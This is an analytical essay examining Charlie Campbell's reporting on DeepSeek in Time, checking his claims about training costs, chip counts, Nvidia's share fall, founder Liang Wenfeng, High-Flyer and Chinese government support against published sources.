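# Charlie Campbell's reporting on DeepSeek in Time

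## Campbell, DeepSeek and the articles

Charlie Campbell is an editor at large at Time, the American news magazine, and has worked in Asia for most of his career. DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It was little known outside the field until January 2025, when it released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems, apparently at a fraction of the cost. American technology shares fell, and an adviser to President Trump briefed senior officials at the White House on the news.

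Campbell wrote or co-wrote three articles that deal with DeepSeek. *Liang Wenfeng* (2025) is a single paragraph on the company's founder, written for Time's annual list of influential people. *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year* (2025) is a cover story he wrote with Andrew R. Chow and Billy Perrigo. *How China Caught Up on AI* (2026) is a long feature that covers DeepSeek as one company among many. Three articles is a small number for a story of this size, and none of them dates from the weeks when the story broke.

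### Campbell's career

Campbell graduated from Glasgow University and began reporting at the Argentina Independent in Buenos Aires, according to World Media Group's *Charlie Campbell*, an undated biography. He then worked for local newspapers in East London before moving to Thailand as a travel writer. He next worked for The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news organisation in exile. Time hired him in 2013 as a reporter in its Hong Kong office, where he later became an associate editor. His coverage from there included elections in Cambodia, the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 and the military coup in Thailand, according to the World Economic Forum's *Charlie Campbell*.

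He moved to Beijing as a correspondent and then to Shanghai as East Asia bureau chief. About eleven years after joining the magazine, he was a senior correspondent in Singapore, writing on business, technology and geopolitics across Asia. The Milken Institute's *Charlie Campbell* and Bay of Bengal Conversation's *Charlie Campbell* both give "China bureau chief" as an earlier title. These conference biographies agree on the main points, but the Milken Institute notes that speakers supply their own, so they amount to Campbell's account of himself. By the time he wrote about Liang in 2025, Time called him an editor at large.

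Before the AI boom, Campbell wrote cover stories on the Christchurch mosque shootings, the Covid-19 pandemic and the Dalai Lama, and interviewed the leaders of the Philippines, South Korea, Thailand and Pakistan. He is a foreign correspondent with long experience of China. Billy Perrigo, whose name recurs in Time's coverage of DeepSeek, is a London correspondent who covers the technology industry, according to his Time author page. The difference shows in the feature, where Campbell writes a lot about Chinese executives, subsidies and regulators and very little about how DeepSeek's models work.

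### V3 and R1

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a research lab less than two years before Time's explainer on the company appeared on 27 January 2025. DeepSeek's stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human-level ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Its efficient 2024 models had already forced Chinese competitors to cut their prices.

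DeepSeek announced V3, a general-purpose large language model, on 26 December 2024. Large language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Engineers make one by feeding a neural network enormous quantities of text until it becomes good at predicting the next "token", a word or a fragment of a word. They then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the responses they want, which makes the model more like an assistant. On standard tests V3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *What is DeepSeek*, a guide to the company. V3 also beat every model that Meta, until then the leading American supplier of freely available models, had released.

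DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, after a preview version the previous November. Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts answering at once, a reasoning model first works through the problem in writing, step by step, and may check a result or drop an approach that fails. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, called this "just thinking out loud, basically" in WGBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025). OpenAI had introduced the method with its o1 model. It improves the quality of answers but takes more computing power for each one.

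Researchers call that extra computation "test-time compute". The term covers only the work a model does while answering a question, but press accounts often confused it with the training that makes a model good at using that computation. WGBH, for instance, described "test time scaling" as models showing their train of thought and then using it for further training. DeepSeek's researchers did report something new about how they trained R1. They wrote that "we simply provide it with the right incentives", and the model developed problem-solving strategies without being explicitly taught them.

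Time's explainer described R1 as a model that had taught itself to reason more or less from scratch, without being "pretrained" on human-labelled data as its rivals were. This wording is loose, because R1 started from V3, which had been pretrained in the usual way on a vast body of human writing. DeepSeek changed the later stage of training, where rewards replaced much of the training on examples prepared by people.

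R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and reasoning, but o1 Pro still had the better reputation at the time, so R1 was close to the front without taking the lead. In both the profile and the feature, Campbell wrote that DeepSeek had released a "generative AI platform" comparable to ChatGPT. That is fair as a summary for general readers, but it doesn't separate the model, R1, whose counterpart was o1, from DeepSeek's free chatbot app, which was the counterpart of ChatGPT. Campbell wrote that the app had passed ChatGPT "by February" to become the top free app in Apple's American store. It had done so by 27 January.

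The distinction between V3 and R1 also matters when discussing cost, because the $6 million figure that made headlines in January 2025 appears in some articles as the cost of R1 and in others as the cost of V3.

### Open weights, chips and export controls

Anyone may download and run DeepSeek's models because the company publishes their weights, the numbers set inside the network during training. eHangzhou's *Hangzhou tech company CEOs make TIME100 AI list* (2025) described R1 as the first open-weight model to challenge OpenAI's newest release. The leading American companies mostly kept their weights private. Journalists usually called DeepSeek's models "open source", but DeepSeek released less than that term implies. It did not disclose its training data, so outsiders can use and modify R1 but cannot rebuild it.

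Training and running such models takes graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia first made these chips for video games, but they also suit neural networks, which need a very large number of simple calculations done at once. By 2025 Nvidia had a near-monopoly on advanced GPUs. Its most important supplier is TSMC, which manufactures the chips mainly in Taiwan.

The United States uses that position against China. Its export controls ban the sale to Chinese buyers of the most powerful AI chips, the kind used in American data centres, but allow the sale of weaker versions. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 and R1 on about 2,000 second-tier Nvidia chips. If so, a Chinese company had got near the frontier despite the controls, which were holding China back less than Washington had hoped. Some Americans in the industry believed that DeepSeek had a large stock of banned chips, which would mean the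 controls had been evaded. Either possibility was awkward for the policy, which is a large part of why a new chatbot from Hangzhou became a political story.

The rules on selling chips to China changed while Campbell was writing about them. On 8 December 2025, three days before the Person of the Year story came out, Trump said he would allow the sale of Nvidia's H200, which was more powerful than anything the Chinese manufacturer Huawei could offer but weaker than the chips on sale in America. In the feature, seven weeks later, Campbell cited a Reuters report that Beijing was blocking imports of the H200, and presumed that the aim was to create demand for Chinese chips.

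### Who wrote what

Time's first substantial article on R1 was the explainer, published on the Monday when American technology shares fell. Bloomberg published a similar piece the same morning, *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?* (Rai and Purnell, 2025). The Time piece runs to well over a thousand words under plain question headings. It draws on comments from an investment strategist at Pictet, two executives of Gladstone AI (a firm that works closely with the American government) and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University. The magazine's staff also tried the model and found that it would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

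Nothing connects Campbell with this article, though his beat and later work might suggest that he wrote it. The author is probably Billy Perrigo, because the article closes with an invitation to write to him, and Time normally gives the writer's own address there. Perrigo certainly wrote the magazine's next piece on the subject, *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025), which discussed a side effect of R1's training that had worried researchers and was written for the issue of 24 February. No article on DeepSeek under Campbell's name is known from the period between the release of V3 and the end of March 2025. A short news item could have been missed, but a major report is unlikely to have been.

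Campbell's first known text on DeepSeek is therefore the profile of Liang from April 2025, about three months after R1. It belongs to the Time 100, the magazine's yearly list of the people it considers most influential. Like all entries on the list, it is one paragraph of around 200 words explaining why the person deserves the place. It has no interviewees, and its one quotation from Liang comes from Chinese media. Campbell covers the model, the fall in Nvidia's value, the app's success, Liang's village childhood in Guangdong and his invitation to meet President Xi Jinping, which leaves no room to question any of it. He states as fact that DeepSeek had used "just a fraction" of the advanced Nvidia chips, although Time's explainer had reported doubts about this in January.

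Nine months later, Campbell's wording was more careful than in the profile. In the cover story of 11 December 2025, he wrote that DeepSeek "claimed" to have built its model in a few months with less advanced chips, and that its researchers "appeared" to have reproduced OpenAI's reasoning methods with far less computation. In the feature of January 2026, he described the company as "purporting" to have used fewer chips and called its claims "hotly contested".

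The cover story, by far the longest of the three, covers the whole AI industry in 2025. Its authors and five other contributors reported it on three continents, through dozens of conversations. DeepSeek comes up in two passages. The first is set in Washington in Trump's first week back in office, when the adviser Sriram Krishnan went to the White House to brief officials on R1. It again quotes Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan since speaking to Time in January, and who called DeepSeek's breakthrough "a wake-up call that we needed". The second is set in China, where Xi pressed other technology companies to follow DeepSeek's example and investors poured money into a group of start-ups that became known as the "AI Tigers".

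The story has three bylines, so no one outside Time can be certain who wrote which part. The passages about China are probably Campbell's, because much of the same material appears under his name alone seven weeks later. The later article repeats the list of the six Tigers and, in nearly the same words, a sentence about China's decades of "harvesting" American intellectual property. It also repeats an estimate by Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, that China is "a few years" behind on chips. The feature and the cover story evidently draw on some of the same interviews, so they should count as one source where they agree about China.

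*How China Caught Up on AI* appeared on 27 January 2026, a year to the day after the market fall. It is about 3,000 words long and credits Perrigo with additional reporting in Silicon Valley. It covers China's attempt to win by spreading AI through its economy, and the access is impressive. Campbell spoke to He Xiaopeng, whose company XPeng makes electric cars and humanoid robots, at his headquarters in Guangzhou. Campbell also talked to Li, Yan Junjie of the model developer MiniMax, Peng Zhihui of the robot maker AgiBot and James Peng of the robotaxi company Pony.ai. The longest portrait is of Zhu Song-chun, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 and now leads a state-sponsored institute there. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the American scholar Jeffrey Ding give outside views.

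None of the three texts contains an interview with Liang or anyone else at DeepSeek. In the feature, Liang appears as a friend of Yan's, as an example of a founder who never studied abroad, and in a quotation again taken from Chinese media. The $6 million figure is also second-hand. It appears in a passage on Zhu's low opinion of Silicon Valley's spending, and it is hard to tell whether Campbell is vouching for the number or passing on Zhu's argument.

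The words "hotly contested", which refer to the claims about chips, oddly link to Perrigo's article of February 2025. That article opens with a different dispute, about whether people can keep control of models trained the way R1 was, which worries researchers. Time's explainer would have been a better reference for the doubts about DeepSeek's chips.

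## The training cost and Nvidia's fall

Campbell claimed that DeepSeek needed few advanced chips and that V3 cost $6 million. His profile stated the claim about chips as fact, but his later feature qualified it with "purporting" and "hotly contested". He gave the cost without any such qualification. In the feature's passage on Zhu Song-chun, he offers as "Exhibit A" that a company like DeepSeek can create V3 for $6 million, while Meta has put tens of billions of dollars into AI with few tangible results. Campbell should have been more cautious about the cost than the chips, because DeepSeek's account of the chips it used to train V3 is fairly solid, while the $6 million figure is true only in a narrow sense.

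Time linked the words "hotly contested" to Perrigo's piece on AI safety, but it had a much better article to link to. The follow-up to its explainer, published in the week of the market fall, covered the doubts about DeepSeek's costs, the rumours of a hidden stock of chips and the argument that investors had overreacted.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's researchers published the original figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). They trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for sale to China under American export rules. They measured the work in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour. Pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion tokens. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000,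 and the last stage, which makes it a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. With all 2,048 chips running, the work would take about 57 days.

This sum is an estimate, not an amount DeepSeek paid anyone. The researchers referred to "our cluster" and assumed that renting an H800 would cost $2 an hour. They stated that the total excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which engineers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes. S&P Global noted that it also excludes the cost of talent. The total doesn't cover buying the chips or running the finished model for users either. The researchers used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning in the last stage of training, but their table has no line for the cost of making that model.

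Some critics overstated the omissions. *DeepSeek*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the fine-tuning that follows pre-training among the missing costs, but DeepSeek's table includes it, at $10,000.

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, made the general point better in Michigan Public's *DeepSeek*, an NPR report from the days after the fall. He compared training a model to developing a drug, where the total cost includes the failed clinical trials. DeepSeek had published only the $5.6 million cost of the training run that worked, and Allen had no doubt that the full cost was far higher.

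Other AI companies also pay for failed experiments, so the omission matters most when someone compares DeepSeek's final run with a competitor's whole budget, as Campbell does with Meta. Meta's tens of billions pay for data centres, research and products. A fairer comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or slightly worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). At the same $2 an hour, that would be about $62 million, at least eleven times the cost of DeepSeek's final run. The real gap was somewhat wider, because Meta used H100s, which cost more to rent. That is a remarkable result, but the feature would leave a reader thinking that the gap was several thousandfold.

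Most of the saving comes from V3's design, a "mixture of experts". V3 has 671 billion parameters, many of them divided among small sub-networks called experts. For each token the model selects only a few experts, so it uses just 37 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion for every token, about eleven times as many. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory than the usual 16-bit ones and are faster to process. They also scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged data while calculating, which reduced the time spent waiting.

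The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses V3's size and known rules about how much computation such a model needs to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours. (The predicted cost is only $2.9 million, because the calculation assumes cheaper computing.) DeepSeek reported slightly more hours, 2.8 million, which is evidence against the suspicion that it hid most of the final run. But this kind of check can't detect abandoned experiments.

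Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, also accepted that the efficiency gains were impressive but denied that they were a break with the past. In an essay that Time's follow-up quoted, he called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and said the novelty was that a Chinese company had got there first. Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor, but his argument is sound. Press reports often compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million to train but was almost two years older. Anthropic had spent a "few tens of millions" of dollars training a more recent Claude model.

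### R1's own cost

Time's explainer and The Dispatch's *Why DeepSeek Is Rattling Markets, Explained* both gave $6 million as the supposed cost of R1. Campbell correctly gave the figure as the cost of V3. DeepSeek published no figure for R1 until September 2025, when Nature printed a revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with the costs in its supplementary material.

The researchers started from the pre-trained V3 and used 512 H800s. They first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason purely from rewards, for about 198 hours. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. The researchers then trained R1 in several stages, which took about 80 hours on the same chips. Creating training examples for R1 used another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent.

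| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The new figure of $294,000 also caused confusion. A copy of the Reuters story ran under the headline *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), as though the $6 million had been an exaggeration. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly reported that the $294,000 was in addition to what DeepSeek had spent on V3. Since V3 accounts for 95% of the combined sum, those who had said in January that R1 cost $6 million were close to the right total, though for the wrong reason.

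This sum is also incomplete. Before training R1, the researchers tried their methods on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using Nvidia's older A100 chips, but they did not report how many hours that took.

### 2,000 chips or 50,000

Before the market fell, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, told CNBC in Davos that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s but could not talk about them because of the export controls. DeepSeek had reported only about 2,000 chips, all of them H800s. DeepSeek's number is the size of the cluster that trained V3, while Wang's is the company's supposed total stock, so both could be true, although many people thought they conflicted. A company with 50,000 chips might well use 2,000 of them for one training run and the rest for experiments, other models and answering users.

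DeepSeek's number is much better supported than Wang's. It fits the hours, the dates and the size of the model, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Wang introduced his with "my understanding is" and gave no source in the remarks that the press quoted. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who owns the competing company xAI, replied "Obviously" on his social network. It also quoted Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, who doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s and said he put little trust in what Chinese companies say. None of these remarks is evidence for Wang's number. Nvidia disputed Wang's claim, according to The Dispatch, but it would have been awkward for Nvidia if a Chinese customer had turned out to own so many banned chips.

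SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published a more detailed estimate. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many H20s, another weakened model for China. DeepSeek shared these chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. The estimate was made from outside the company and could be wrong by a lot, but it is specific, and it includes far fewer H100s than Wang claimed. All three chips are versions of the same Nvidia design, so a rumour about the whole family could easily have become one about H100s.

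Some of the very large sums in later accounts probably come from estimates of this kind. In a Hoover Institution paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston wrote that experts put the "true compute costs" of V3 at nearly half a billion dollars. That figure is hard to interpret because chips that cost hundreds of millions of dollars remain in use after V3 is finished, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows what share of their cost belongs to one model.

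More recent figures give a better idea of what the company spends. DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan, or roughly $170 million, on AI infrastructure in 2025, including rented servers and newly bought chips, according to Huang Tianyuan's *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (2026), which cites the technology publication The Information. This total is about 30 times the published cost of V3 and leaves out everything bought earlier.

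The profile's statement that DeepSeek used "just a fraction" of Nvidia's best chips therefore holds for the training run. NPR reported that other companies had used 10,000 GPUs or more to get similar results, and the H800 wasn't Nvidia's best chip. The statement had no support in April 2025 if applied to all the chips DeepSeek owned, and Campbell was right to hedge it later.

### What users paid

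In the profile, Campbell refers to "the buzz around DeepSeek's low-cost AI", which could mean that the AI was cheap to make or cheap to use. The second claim was much easier to verify because DeepSeek and OpenAI both published their prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for every million tokens that R1 produced, and OpenAI charged about 27 times as much, $60, for the same amount from o1. The ratio was the same for the text that users sent in, at 55 cents against $15, according to The Nightly's *DeepSeek's AI claims have shaken the world*. A long answer of 10,000 tokens, including the model's written reasoning, would cost about two cents from R1 and 60 cents from o1.

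These prices don't show what DeepSeek spent to produce an answer. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists warned in Time's follow-up that the low price might be "an attention-grabbing strategy" and that DeepSeek could be losing money on every query. OpenAI's price may also have included a large profit, since o1 had had little competition. R1's mixture-of-experts design does make it cheap to run, so some of the price difference surely reflected lower running costs. R1 was cheap mainly by comparison with o1. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and much weaker model, cost less than R1, at 15 cents per million input tokens.

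DeepSeek's low price threatened American AI companies more directly than its low training cost did, because a customer choosing between R1 and o1 has no reason to care what either cost to develop. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told Time that DeepSeek's pricing would erode profit margins in the West and give private investors less reason to keep funding ever larger models.

### The market

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January 2025, cutting the company's value by $589 billion, which Campbell's profile fairly rounds to $600 billion. The fall came a week after R1's release and a month after V3's. The $5.576 million training cost had therefore been public since December, and investors were reacting to the sudden attention as much as to any new fact. The profile omits Tuesday's 8.8% rise, which recovered a little over two-fifths of the loss and left the shares about 10% below Friday's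 close.

Campbell also called the loss the largest for a single company in American stock-market history, which was true when he wrote. But a record in dollars depends heavily on the size of the company, and Nvidia had been the most valuable in the world that month. Many companies have lost a larger share of their value in a day than Nvidia's 17%. Once Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, a 12% fall would have been enough to break the record.

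Fortune (2025) explained why investors sold. Nvidia's chips are one of the biggest costs of developing advanced AI. If DeepSeek had matched the American models with a fraction of the computation, other companies could copy its methods and keep up while buying fewer chips. Luca Paolini, the chief strategist at Pictet Asset Management, expected some reduction in investment at a time when share prices already reflected expectations of very strong growth. This reasoning relied on taking DeepSeek's account at face value. Investors who believed Wang would have had much less reason to sell, because if DeepSeek had needed 50,000 H100s to build R1, competing with the American models would still require large purchases of Nvidia's chips.

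Cheaper models do not necessarily reduce demand for chips. A company that learns to train a model with a tenth of the computation can save the money, but it can also use the same chips to train a better model. Lower prices can also increase use. If the cost of an answer falls by nine-tenths and people ask for 20 times as many answers, the total demand for computation doubles. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made this argument on the day of the fall by posting a link to the Wikipedia page on the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons had noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because efficiency made coal power cheap enough for new uses. Reasoning models strengthen the argument because they give better answers when they use more computing power. But Nadella had an interest in making it, as Microsoft was spending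 tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and the paradox holds only if demand grows faster than costs fall.

Demand for Nvidia's chips did grow. The company reported sales of about $130 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2025 and about $216 billion for the next one. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, up from about $3.5 trillion before the fall. These figures don't prove that efficiency raised demand, since AI companies had many reasons to buy chips and Nvidia might have sold even more without DeepSeek. But the collapse in orders that investors feared in January 2025 had not happened by the time Campbell wrote the feature a year later. He again mentioned that R1 had "sent markets reeling", and again left out what happened next.

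According to Huang Tianyuan, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion) on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, nine times as much as in all of 2025. Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* that the rising cost of computing had forced the company to reconsider its long resistance to outside investors.

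## Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer and the Chinese government

DeepSeek could do without outside investors for so long because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was already rich from running a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Campbell doesn't name the fund in either the profile or the feature. He presents Liang as a village boy who never studied abroad and wasn't looking for a quick profit. Most of these details are right, but they don't explain how an unknown start-up could pay for thousands of Nvidia GPUs.

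### Campbell's portrait of Liang

In the profile, Campbell wrote that Liang grew up in "a tiny village" in Guangdong and studied computer science at Zhejiang University. Liang told the Chinese business outlet Waves in 2024 that he came from a "fifth-tier city" in the province, where his father taught at a primary school. The two accounts are compatible, since Chinese cities usually govern a good deal of countryside. Liang recalled that Guangdong offered so many ways to make money in the 1990s that other parents came to his family's home and said studying was useless.

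Campbell describes Liang's degree as "computer science", which is close enough for general readers but probably not the degree's name. According to Waves, Liang studied artificial intelligence in the university's department of electrical engineering. The feature is less accurate when it introduces Liang as one of a generation of "self-taught" AI visionaries. Campbell seems to mean that they trained neither abroad nor at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, where many older Chinese AI leaders started.

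Liang gave Waves two interviews, one in 2023 and one in July 2024, and otherwise stayed mostly out of public view, according to Reuters's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025). Both of Campbell's quotations come from the second interview. The profile ends with one of them, "We're not looking to make a quick profit", straight after the news that Xi had invited Liang to a meeting in February 2025. Liang said this six months before R1 came out, though in the profile it sounds like a comment on his success.

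The interviewer had asked why DeepSeek did only research when most Chinese AI companies also built applications. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) quotes more of his answer, in which Liang said that Chinese companies had grown used to making money from technology developed elsewhere, and that this could not last. He was criticising China's technology industry at least as much as describing his own motives.

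Campbell also misdated the other quotation. In the feature, he wrote that Liang "pointedly crowed" about his all-Chinese team "upon launching DeepSeek's V2 model in April". DeepSeek released V2, the predecessor of V3, in May 2024, and Liang gave the interview two months later. Because the feature dates from January 2026 and gives no year, a reader would naturally take "April" to mean April 2025 and place V2 after R1.

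"Crowed" is unfair too. Liang had just said there were no wizards on DeepSeek's staff, who were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. The interviewer mentioned a common belief that the 50 best people in the field might not work for Chinese companies, and asked where DeepSeek's staff came from. Liang replied that the V2 team was "all local", conceded that the top 50 might be elsewhere, and hoped DeepSeek could train such people itself.

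### High-Flyer

Liang co-founded High-Flyer in 2015. It is a quantitative hedge fund, so mathematical models choose its trades instead of human analysts, and it used AI to predict how markets would move. The business gave Liang money, engineers and a reason to buy GPUs. By 2021 High-Flyer managed nearly $14 billion, according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI* (2025). That figure may be wrong, because the digest dates the release of V3 a year too early.

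That digest dates High-Flyer's stockpiling of Nvidia chips to 2019. Ma, citing the Financial Times, writes that Liang began buying thousands of them in 2021 as a side project. Both dates precede the American export controls of October 2022. One business partner remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted to build a cluster of 10,000 chips but could not explain why, except that it would change the game. The partner did not take him seriously. By 2024 Waves was describing High-Flyer as the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s.

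Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023. Campbell calls it an "obscure AI startup", and it was little known, but the description doesn't convey how well funded it was. A lab with a rich owner can publish its models, charge little for them and put off making a profit, whereas a start-up living on venture capital has to show its investors some growth. As far as anyone can tell, Liang's lack of interest in quick profit was sincere, but his wealth also made it possible.

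The early purchases also help explain DeepSeek's progress under the export controls, because its owner had bought many good chips while that was still legal. But the 2021 purchases can't have included the H800s used to train V3, which came out only after the controls.

Campbell had little space to discuss the hedge fund High-Flyer in the profile but plenty in the feature. He didn't need to identify the fund himself, because Time's explainer had already named it.

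### The leaked talk of May 2026

A much longer statement of Liang's views became public in July 2026, six months after the feature, when a transcript of his private talk to potential investors spread across Chinese social media. He had spoken in May for 3 hours and 44 minutes. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026). Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) printed the transcript with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced it and that names and numbers might be wrong.

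Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026) reported the best evidence for the transcript in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the newspaper National Business Daily that the meeting took place and that the content was genuine. The gist is therefore probably reliable, though any single figure could be a transcription error.

Liang told the investors that he and his first few dozen colleagues had not started DeepSeek to get rich or take it public. His main theme was "restraint", which he defended on business grounds. He argued that AI might one day account for a tenth of the economy, far too much for one company to keep. He said a company that tried to take it all would meet resistance from every side, and that settling for less would give it a better chance of reaching AGI.

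He then explained how restraint affects prices. DeepSeek charges other companies enough to recover the cost of a new server in ten months, which he described as roughly a sixfold profit, because a server that lasts five years would earn back its price six times. He believed that customers would use almost as much if the price doubled, so DeepSeek was giving up nearly half of its potential revenue. This partly supports the quotation in Campbell's profile, since DeepSeek forgoes income on purpose, but a ten-month return would not be considered slow in most industries.

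Liang also said that DeepSeek had begun with little money and few chips, and that he liked to think of it as a group of ordinary people who had done something extraordinary. That is an odd description of a lab whose parent owned 10,000 A100 chips, though it may have felt true next to ByteDance or Google. Campbell's profile tells much the same story of humble beginnings and also doesn't account for the parent's chips.

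"Money has never been the problem for us," Liang told Waves in 2024, in a line quoted in Time's explainer. He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips. He had changed his mind about money by May 2026, when he said that DeepSeek could spend 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, and still be unable to train a model as large as the biggest then in existence. He still blamed China's lag behind the United States on computing power, not talent, according to Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

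DeepSeek suspended its second round of fundraising days after the posts went viral, partly because the leak frustrated Liang, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). By then, the first round had raised his estimated wealth from $16.7 billion to $36 billion, more than that of any other founder of an AI model developer.

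### The meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium in Beijing held by Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government. Li was collecting opinions on the draft of his annual report to the legislature, and his guests included people from education, culture, health and sport, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). Time's explainer reported that Liang "met with" Li and took this as a sign of how seriously the Communist Party regarded the technology, which makes the symposium sound like a private meeting about AI.

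The invitation was still an honour. Reuters noted how young Liang looked on state television among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies. R1 had only just come out, so the invitation can't have been a reaction to its success. Officials must have noticed the company earlier, perhaps because of V3 or the price war DeepSeek had started in 2024. Liang reportedly told Li that DeepSeek needed more chips. If so, the state had not been supplying as many as he wanted.

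Campbell reports only the second meeting, which took place on 17 February. He writes that Liang was "among the Chinese tech titans invited to meet" Xi. This is accurate, but in a paragraph about Liang it may make the meeting sound more personal than it was. Xi was addressing a symposium on private enterprise, and the audience included people from outside technology. Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, lists the six entrepreneurs who spoke. They included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree and Liu Yonghao of the agricultural company New Hope, but not Liang. State media did not report what any of the six recommended.

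RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, concluded that Xi held the event to encourage private companies to invest and to show that they were driving innovation in fields such as chips, AI and robotics. Observers quoted by Wenxuecity stressed the weak economy and the damage that years of regulatory crackdowns had done to business confidence. Xi praised the prospects of private companies but warned that none could escape investigation if they broke the law.

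A young founder who had just alarmed Silicon Valley suited this purpose well. The two meetings are good evidence that China's leaders knew about DeepSeek and wanted to be seen with its founder, but they are no evidence that the government had paid for its models or directed its research.

### Was the state behind DeepSeek?

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told Time that there was "a good chance" that the Chinese government was supporting DeepSeek and other large Chinese companies "in more than just a monetary way". The explainer gives no evidence for this, and he was speaking of Chinese companies in general. In the same article, his colleague Jeremie Harris asked what would happen when DeepSeek got an allocation of chips from the Communist Party, which implies that it had not yet received one.

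Campbell's feature could easily leave the impression that the state funded DeepSeek, though he never claims this. Right after Liang's remark about his local team, Campbell writes that "the mighty Chinese state provides lavish support". His example is the robot maker AgiBot, which pays neither tax nor rent on its premises in Shanghai, and he gives no similar example for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's early funding appears to have come from Liang. The Information (2026) reported that until the spring of 2026, the company had relied entirely on his personal wealth and had never raised outside money. Other accounts name High-Flyer as the source, but the difference is small because Liang made his fortune through that firm. DeepSeek may still have received tax relief or help from the city of Hangzhou, since Chinese governments offer such support to many technology companies. Any such help would have supplemented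 the funding it already had from a rich owner.

The state later invested in DeepSeek's first outside round, which closed in June 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion and the internet company Tencent 10 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, contributed 1 billion, about 2% of the total, for roughly 0.3% of the company at the reported valuation. The terms left Liang in control.

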